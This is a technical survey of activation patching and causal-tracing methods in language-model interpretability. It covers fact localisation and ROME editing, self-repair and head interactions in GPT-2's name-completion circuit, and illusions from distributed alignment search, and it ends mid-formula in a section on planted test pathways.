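Suppose a researcher replaces both words with random ones and then restores one component at a time. Restoring the head's output doesn't bring back the answer, because the neuron still lacks "Peace", but restoring the neuron's output does, because that output already reflects everything before it. The map would therefore show the neuron and miss the head. If the researcher instead starts from the clean run and corrupts one component at a time, corrupting either one destroys the answer, so this experiment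 finds both.

Restoring is the better test when components are redundant. Some networks, for example, have backup heads that take over only after others fail. Restoring a component may even work through a hidden pathway that ordinary inputs never use.

The two kinds of test have disagreed in real models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced facts in 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, repairs worked best in the early MLPs, roughly as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, repairs worked best in the early attention layers, but keeping those layers' outputs corrupted during a repair barely reduced its effect.

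Choe and colleagues decided that this second test had not suppressed attention enough. They ran a third, setting the outputs of five layers at a time to zero, and it again pointed to attention. They may be right about the second test, but its result would also make sense if the repaired vector could reach the answer without those attention layers. The third test has a problem too, because setting five layers' outputs to zero puts the network in another state that ordinary text doesn't produce.

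### Where to edit a fact

If the middle MLPs store facts, changing their weights should change the facts. Meng and colleagues built an editing method on this idea, called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key vector into a value vector. The key k* stands for the subject, and the value contains what the network recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers search for a value v* that makes the network answer "Paris". They then replace W with

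W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ ÷ (uᵀk*), where u = C⁻¹k*

The matrix C records how keys vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*, so the MLP returns the new value for this subject. The choice of u keeps the change to other stored facts small. On a standard test with GPT-2 XL, 99.8 percent of edits produced the new answer. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of where facts are stored.

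Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing locates a fact. They used 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, which ROME normally edits at layer 6. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero at most others. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that the standard methods edit, but editing the standard layers still changed those facts.

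The choice of which layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. These figures are less striking than they look, because ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every tested layer except the last. Much of what the choice of layer explains may be the failure at the last layer, and there was little other variation for tracing to predict.

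However, Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, leaving much more unexplained, but tracing added at most 3.2 points. Tracing was most useful when the goal was to make the network give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task almost identical to tracing.

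They did not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where a run carries information about a fact, while someone editing the model needs to know where changing the weights will alter the answer. An edit at one layer might override what many other layers contribute.

An example from Benz and colleagues fits this explanation. They converted the residual stream of GPT-2 XL into logits at every layer as the model completed "Elon Musk was born in". "South", for South Africa, became the top candidate at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. The edit seems to have inserted the new answer early, bypassing the process that produced the old one.

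This defence weakens the original argument, because if locating and editing are separate questions, a successful edit can't confirm a location. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested such evidence in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, then searched for the best possible edit at those heads. It made the model about as truthful as retraining all the heads did, but the best edits at 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each sufficient alone, none of which had scored well on the probe. Their experiment concerned truthfulness, not facts about places, but any claim that an edit worked because it was in the right location needs the same comparison with randomly chosen locations.

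Other researchers have found a closer connection between locating a fact and editing it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports that edits hold up better under rewording and retraining when they target the components that first retrieve a fact than when they target those that turn it into an answer. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits work better at layers and words with larger tracing effects. How useful tracing is for editing may therefore depend on the model and on what counts as success.

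Papers also differ on whether to use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses it for each of six models, and notes that in Qwen3 the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites tracing's poor record as a reason to choose layers by their gradients instead.

### How far a location can be narrowed down

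Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had largely stopped using noise, but it remains common in studies of facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the two sites Meng and colleagues found also appear in models that fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one, though the early peak is weaker there.

Finding a layer that matters doesn't show which part of it matters. Lu and colleagues studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In Qwen3-30B, restoring the combined output of the experts at layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90, and a single expert accounted for about half of that. In Mixtral, the expert they selected the same way did worse than the others active in its layer, and the effect came from the pair of experts that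 the model used together. Even in Qwen3, restoring the one expert never made the right token the model's top prediction, and Lu and colleagues caution that their results don't identify where knowledge is stored.

### Recall or guesswork

A network can answer correctly without recalling a fact. It might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examines 1,209 prompts from the collection Meng and colleagues used, all of which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. It judges that 510 of the answers probably relied on such shortcuts, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

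They then built a set of prompts for each of four situations. The exact recall prompts used well-known facts that the model got right under several wordings, with no obvious clue in the name or phrasing. The shortcut prompts used invented people, about whom the model could not have memorised anything. The guess prompts were ones where the model gave an answer of the right kind, such as a city for a birthplace, but the answer changed with the wording. The fourth set was ordinary text that didn't call for a fact.

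Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLPs at the last subject token. With guesses and ordinary text, repairs worked mainly in the late layers at the end of the prompt. With shortcuts, no token stood out.

Saynova and colleagues also traced a mixture of recalled facts, shortcuts and guesses in about equal numbers. The average trace peaked in the middle MLPs, much like the original result, although two thirds of the prompts did not show that peak when traced separately. This supports Meng and colleagues' account of how the network recalls a fact, but it also means the average trace can't show how often the network recalls facts.

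The maps do contain some information about individual prompts. In GPT-2 XL, a small classifier given only the tracing effects identified which of the four situations a prompt came from with 72 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

Confidence complicates the comparison between recall and guessing, because the recalled facts tended to have higher probabilities than the other answers, and the traces within each set differed between high and low probabilities. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* likewise finds sharper peaks for facts that a model predicts with high confidence. Some of the difference between recall and guessing may therefore come from how much probability the network assigns to its answer, regardless of how it reached that answer.

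## Patching attention heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit

Causal tracing narrows a fact down to a range of layers. For name completion, a simpler task, researchers have identified the individual attention heads involved and worked out what most of them do. That makes the task useful for checking whether patching a head measures what the head contributes to an undisturbed run. Often it doesn't, because other parts of the network respond to the patch.

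### Finding the name that appears once

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapped names on a task called indirect object identification. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave the bag to", the network should answer "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, does this task. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the repeated name.

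"Interpretability in the Wild" uses path patching, a narrower form of activation patching, to find the heads that write the answer. It replaces a head's output with its output on a prompt about three unrelated people, but only along the direct route to the logits, so the other heads still receive its original output. It then works backwards to find the earlier heads that determine where the answer-writing heads attend.

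The final circuit has 26 heads. Nine early heads detect that "John" appears twice and where it first appeared. Four S-Inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) bring this information to the last token, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three Name Mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Two Negative Name Movers instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the penalty in training when the network's answer is wrong. The other eight heads are Backup Name Movers, which the researchers discovered only after removing the Name Movers.

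With every head outside the circuit replaced by its average output, the network kept 87 percent of the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also tested their account by changing only the input text. If the network relies on detecting the repeated name, it should do worse when both names are repeated. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the network rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23 percent of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, it made this error only 0.4 percent of the time. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. But because the test doesn't patch anything inside the network, the result can't come from a patch that was too large.

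### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They repeated the path patching on the network without these heads, found other heads writing the answer, and called the eight strongest of these "Backup Name Movers". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one of them, head 10.6 (layer 10, head 6, counting from 0), already attends to the right name in the intact network but directly adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. Without the Name Movers, it adds 0.21.

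Researchers call this self-repair. The effect of removing a head therefore understates its contribution, much as the change in IgG level in myeloma patients understates the change in the tumour.

Researchers measure self-repair by removing a head and comparing the change in the right answer's logit with the change in the head's direct effect. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to that logit if everything else stays the same.

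self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they removed one attention layer, a later one contributed more. They removed each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts. Self-repair was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

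Only part of this effect came from one layer taking over from another. The late MLPs in this model tend to lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that answer was removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the MLP's response, so the logit falls by 0.3. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, even though nothing has replaced the head. The head's net contribution was 0.3, so in this case removing it measures that contribution correctly.

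Normalisation also contributes. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the number S by which the network divides it before computing the logits falls to a smaller value S′, and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that if no other component responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

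With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. This part of self-repair is a side effect of removing the head, and it can be especially large when researchers set the head's output to zero instead of replacing it with the output from another text.

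In measurements of single heads on ordinary text across several families of models, self-repair was common but incomplete. It varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. A fixed correction factor, like the lumped constant for deoxyglucose, would therefore not correct for it.

The researchers also saw backup heads copying names in ordinary text, so these heads don't act only when other heads fail. One possible explanation is that several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it sends a signal that keeps the later ones from repeating it.

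Other researchers have looked for the source of self-repair in the undamaged network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent repair is opposition that was already present before the ablation. On the name task, all seven heads that followed its dose-response rule provided this kind of opposition. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, even in ordinary runs. The cosine between the outputs of adjacent layers averaged about −0.2. But GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this cancellation can't explain self-repair in its name circuit.

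*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both processes in one model, Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text, one at a time, backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it. When the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads, the backup heads did not contribute more, so they must respond to a less direct effect of the removal.

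### Two effects for one head

Removing a head from a clean run and restoring it in a counterfactual run can give different results, as the last section described. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the difference. Let a be the clean input, a′ the counterfactual input, M the head and Y the logit difference. Y(a, M(a′)) is the result of the clean run with the head's counterfactual output inserted, and Y(a′, M(a)) is the result of the counterfactual run with its clean output inserted. Then

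removal effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))
restoration effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction effect:

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

The removal effect therefore equals the restoration effect plus the interaction. Both experiments swap the same two outputs of the same head, but the rest of the network is in a different state in each.

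Suppose a network has two heads, each with an output of 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual input, and its answer is the larger of the two. The clean run gives 1 and the counterfactual run gives 0. Removing one head from the clean run changes nothing, because the other still supplies a 1. Restoring one head in the counterfactual run raises the answer from 0 to 1. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Two other ways of combining the heads give different results:

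| Network's answer | Removal | Restoration | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger output | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The smaller output | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| The sum | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A negative interaction suggests that heads can stand in for each other, and a positive one that they need each other. GPT-2 small contains examples of both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using unrelated names in the counterfactual prompts:

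| Head | Role | Restoration | Removal | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | +0.481 | +0.113 | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Detects the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

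Restoring head 9.9 has a larger effect than restoring any other head, but removing it has only the twelfth-largest effect. Removing head 9.6, another Name Mover, improves the network's performance.

The S-Inhibition head shows the reverse pattern because the counterfactual prompts contain neither "Mary" nor "John". Restoring a Name Mover's output inserts "Mary" directly, but restoring an S-Inhibition head's output only changes where the Name Movers attend, and these prompts have no "Mary" for them to copy.

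Ranking heads by removal will therefore underrate those that other heads can substitute for, while ranking them by restoration will miss those that work only through other heads. The two rankings can differ without either being wrong, because they measure different things.

### What limits the interaction

Let z be the residual stream in the counterfactual run at the point where the head writes to it. Going from the counterfactual to the clean input changes the head's output by m, and changes everything that reaches the same point by other routes by r. If f is the function that the later layers compute, then

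restoration effect = f(z + m) − f(z)
removal effect = f(z + r + m) − f(z + r)

Both add the same m, but from different starting points. They differ only if the slope of f in the direction of m changes between z and z + r. A change of slope is curvature, which leads to the bound that Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove:

|interaction| ≤ length of m × length of r × greatest curvature

The greatest curvature is the largest second derivative of f, in any direction, within the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. For example, let f(x) = x², with z = 0 and m = r = 1. Restoration gives 1 and removal gives 4 − 1 = 3, so the interaction is 2. The second derivative of x² is 2 everywhere, so the bound is also 2. Halving both m and r reduces the interaction to 0.5.

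If f is linear, or any other sum of a function of m and a function of r, its slope along m doesn't depend on r, so the interaction is zero no matter how far the activations move.

The bound also affects the choice of dose. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six heads from their clean to their counterfactual outputs, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Halving the change to a head therefore roughly halves the interaction. If the effect is also roughly proportional to the change, it halves too, and the interaction remains about the same share of the effect. So a smaller patch doesn't bring removal and restoration into agreement, but a counterfactual prompt closer to the original can, because it also shortens r.

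The measurements fit this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked each model's heads by removal and by restoration, then correlated the two rankings:

| Task | Model | Counterfactual prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Name completion | GPT-2 small | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Name completion | GPT-2 small | Unrelated names | 0.509 |
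| Name completion | GPT-2 medium | Unrelated names | 0.15 |

The low correlations probably make the problem look worse than it is. In GPT-2 small, with unrelated names, 92 of the 144 heads have restoration effects between −0.008 and +0.006, so their ranking depends on tiny differences. But the heads that matter most for the task also change rank, including head 9.9.

Patching between similar prompts can miss heads that matter. When the two names trade places, none of the four Induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, is in the top 26 of the removal ranking, though one of them, head 5.5, comes second when the names are unrelated. This is probably because these heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name. That position stays the same when the names trade places, and a patch can't reveal information that is the same in both runs.

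Researchers often test patching methods on networks whose workings they know in advance. Tracr makes such networks by translating short, human-written programs into transformer weights. It gives each variable its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each step reads only the variables it needs, so most effects simply add. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where a patch changed the output. These networks are therefore an easier test of a patching method than GPT-2.

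### Removing heads together

Heads that researchers remove together also interact. Removing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but removing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is removed, so the separate effects of removing the two groups don't add up to the effect of removing both.

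Wang and colleagues had described four of the eight Backup Name Movers as behaving like Name Movers. By removing heads in combination, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of these four (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) matter about as much whether or not the Name Movers are present, so these heads work alongside the Name Movers instead of replacing them. Head 10.2 is more of a backup. The effect of removing it grows from 0.05 to 0.31 once the Name Movers are gone, yet its own interaction with the rest of the network is only −0.07. Head 11.2 switches from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

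Measuring heads one at a time, even by both removal and restoration, doesn't show which heads will take over when others are removed. Researchers have to remove heads in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional head. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when checking their circuit. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups, affected the circuit and the full network similarly. But a worst-case search found sets whose removal made the logit differences of the two diverge by as much as 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference.

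### Does an effect carry over?

Suppose patching a Name Mover changes the logit difference by 0.5. A researcher predicting what the circuit will do after an earlier head changes would like to assume that the Name Mover still contributes 0.5. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one head at a time can't test this assumption in general.

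Describe the earlier head's output by a number p and the later head's by a number q, both 0 in the clean run, and suppose the later head simply copies the earlier one, so that q = p unless someone intervenes. Now compare two possible networks:

Y = p + q
Y = p + q + 5p(q − p)

If a researcher patches the first head to 1, q also becomes 1, and both networks give 2. If the researcher patches only the second head to 1, p stays at 0, and both give 1. No patch to a single head can distinguish the networks, because every such patch leaves p = 0 or q = p, and the extra term is zero in either case. But if the researcher sets p to 1 and holds q at 0, the first network gives 1 and the second gives −4.

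Kadu and colleagues consider all formulas up to the third degree and assume that each head's output depends linearly on the outputs of earlier heads. The share of this set's dimensions left undetermined by patching one head at a time grows with the number of heads, from 30 percent for two heads to 71.4 percent for five.

Real networks aren't exactly linear. In 185 experiments on pairs of attention layers in three models, patching one layer at a time could in principle distinguish every pair of third-degree formulas, but often only weakly. In 171 of the experiments, patching both layers together made the mean-square signal from the kind of term in the example above more than ten times as large.

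The direct test requires four runs. Let u be a replacement output for an S-Inhibition head and v one for a Name Mover, and let 0 stand for a head's clean output. Then

T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the Name Mover's effect after the S-Inhibition head has changed. The second is its effect while the S-Inhibition head is clean, which an ordinary patch measures. If the two effects are equal, T is zero. An ordinary experiment includes neither run in the first bracket, because the Name Mover normally recomputes its output when the S-Inhibition head changes. In both runs, the researchers set that output themselves.

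The experiments covered the 12 pairs formed by four S-Inhibition heads and three Name Movers in GPT-2 small, on three prompts each. Of the 36 experiments, 31 ran properly and produced enough variation in the output to analyse. Each used 256 combinations of u and v. The root mean square of T had a median of 0.007 logits across experiments, or 2.62 percent when measured as a share of the Name Mover's typical effect. The largest deviation for a single combination in each experiment had a median of 17.4 percent of that effect.

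A replication on 24 new prompts met both size limits that Kadu and colleagues had preregistered, in all eight sentence templates. The limits were not very strict, because the team had chosen them after seeing the first results. One was 0.10 logits, more than ten times the median in the first experiments. The other was 1 percent of the full range of the Name Mover's effect, about six and a half times its typical effect in those experiments.

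They also planned to compare these pairs with pairs in which an early head unrelated to the task replaced the S-Inhibition head. Most values of T for those pairs were too close to the computer's rounding error for a fair comparison. The test therefore shows that T is small for the circuit's own pairs, but not whether it is larger than for pairs with an unrelated head.

### Why both results can be true

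Both papers calculate a difference between differences in the same circuit, but they change different things, so an interaction of −2.281 for a Name Mover and a change of 2.62 percent don't necessarily conflict. For the interaction, Vaidyanathan and colleagues switch the rest of the network between two whole prompts, one of which doesn't mention Mary. Kadu and colleagues change one S-Inhibition head and leave the prompt alone, so the bound's r is probably much shorter in their test.

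Kadu and colleagues also set the Name Mover's output directly, which blocks the main route by which an S-Inhibition head influences it. Normally the S-Inhibition head changes where the Name Mover attends, and so what it writes. With that output fixed, the test measures only how the rest of the network combines the two heads' outputs, which is nearly additive. Sokoloff cut the inputs to a brain structure for a similar reason. Kadu and colleagues say that they did not test the attention route and that their result doesn't contradict the circuit Wang and colleagues described.

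Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not block that route when they removed pairs of heads. Removing S-Inhibition head 8.6 reduced the effect of removing Negative Name Mover 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62. The four-point test used different pairs, so its figures aren't directly comparable with these. But the result means that a researcher who changes an S-Inhibition head and lets the later heads respond can't rely on the 2.62 percent figure.

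## Planted hidden pathways: right answers by the wrong route

GPT-2's backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, so a patch that makes them contribute more still works through parts the network normally uses. But a patch can work through a hidden pathway, which ordinary inputs never activate. If that pathway produces the expected answer, the experiment looks successful but doesn't show how the network normally reaches that answer. Similarly, a labelled substance could reach the right organ by a route the natural substance never takes.

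This is hard to study because researchers usually can't tell which successes are genuine. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built hidden pathways into real language models so that they would know when a patch had used one.

### Ordinary values in a combination that never occurs

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a circle to show how a patch can leave the natural distribution. Suppose the activations for one kind of input have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other produces (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

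√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 1.41r. Each coordinate has a value that occurs in ordinary runs, but the two never occur together. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with its sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem. Any other shape contains two points that a patch can combine into one outside it.

Grant and colleagues also checked three methods on language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and distributed alignment search (explained below). All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than two natural samples differed from each other. They point out that this alone doesn't make the conclusions of such experiments wrong.

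### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergences from the natural distribution have no effect. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v changes nothing afterwards. Grant and colleagues call such divergences harmless. They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in situations the researcher did not test.

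They give an example with four inputs (a, b, c, d) and three hidden units, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if its units add up to more than zero. Classes A and B each have two natural activations. Subtracting the average for B from the average for A gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which a researcher might add to a B activation to turn it into an A.

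| Activation | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered activations give the answer "A". With B2 the answer comes from unit 1, which A1 also uses. With B1 it comes entirely from unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation. A researcher who saw only the answers would count both as successes.

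One possible safeguard is to move each altered activation to the nearest point between A1 and A2. Both altered activations then become (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three units are zero, and the patch no longer works. Grant and colleagues conclude that the original effect came from the divergence. But the network doesn't classify this point as A, even though it is the exact average of A1 and A2, so a point between natural activations isn't necessarily natural.

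A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only later. In an extended version of the network, unit 3 also raises the score of a third answer, C. The patched B1 still gives "A" in most contexts, but a moderate signal from elsewhere changes its answer to "C", even though that signal is too weak to make any natural activation produce "C".

Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim being made. The route an intervention takes may not matter to someone who only wants to control a model's output, but it does matter to someone who wants to know how the model works.

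### Learning which direction to patch

Researchers who want to change just one of the pieces of information in an activation can patch a single direction instead of the whole vector. If v is a direction of length 1, h the original activation and h_s the one from the other run, the patched activation is

h′ = h + (v·h_s − v·h)v

Amnesic probing sets the component along a direction to zero. This patch instead replaces that component with its value from the other run and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

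Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions. They illustrate the need for it with a network that answers "true" only if both its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

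The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1) the sum is 0.60, so the answer is "false". Suppose a researcher thinks h₁ stands for the first input and replaces it with its value from a run on (1, 1). The answer should become "true", but the sum rises only to 1.54, so it stays "false". If the researcher first rotates the activation back by 20 degrees, each coordinate equals one input. Replacing the first coordinate and rotating forward then gives a sum of 1.88, and the answer is "true".

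DAS learns the rotation. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following and uses it to predict the output after each swap. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, with the network's weights fixed, to make the patched network's outputs match these predictions as often as possible. The share of outputs that match is called the interchange intervention accuracy. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. On this task, DAS reached 100 percent, while the best search over groups of whole neurons reached 60 percent.

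*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes an extension of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS to look for the information that determines a model's choice of pronoun.

However, DAS is trained to produce the expected answer, so a high score may reflect how well it searched. Geiger and colleagues tested it on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not control the small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. The larger networks had enough random structure for DAS to find some that changed the output as intended.

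### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how DAS can find a direction v that works for the wrong reason. A patch along v can change the answer only if activations differ along v between the two runs and changing them along v affects the output. A single direction can combine two unrelated parts, one that differs between the runs and another that affects the output.

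Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero for every input. Patching from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1, along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). Unit 3 still holds 1, but the difference in unit 1 between the two runs has activated unit 2. The output is therefore 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the real signal.

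Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small's name-completion task. They used DAS to find two directions that carry the order of the two names, one among the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions among its neurons can't affect anything later. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100 percent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

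| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part Name Movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

As in the small network, removing a part of the MLP direction that has no effect of its own eliminates most of the direction's effect, but this doesn't happen with the residual stream direction. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding one reveals little about what the MLP has learned. They recommend using DAS on the residual stream, which every update at a position must pass through, and checking the result in other ways.

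They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. They also showed that editing a fact with ROME is often nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction in an MLP. This could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing had not located them, since the edit may create a new route.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry is common but don't accept that it is an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction may include a disconnected part.

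To show this, they applied the test to unit 3 of the copying network, which does carry the signal. Removing the disconnected part of unit 3's direction shrinks it from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore seems to reject the correct direction, but only if the vector is left at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code, the patch gives 5 again. The misleading direction then gives 5 as well, because a network with a single output has only one direction left once the disconnected ones are removed. So we can't settle the argument with this small network. The test is more informative for an MLP with 768 outputs.

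Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2 percent of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a reduction of almost half from one of them is substantial. For the factual experiments, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, a test many directions could pass.

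The MLP result could also mean that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, and that patching one upsets the balance. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because it would have to happen in a great many layers, but they admit they have no definition of the true explanation to compare against.

### Pathways with a known answer

Liu and Chen made the missing comparison by adding pathways to Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, and the 1.4B and 6.9B versions of Pythia. In one task, the model completes phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the other, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

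Each pathway consists of 24 units placed in a layer after the patch. A unit computes

unit = ReLU(u·x − b)

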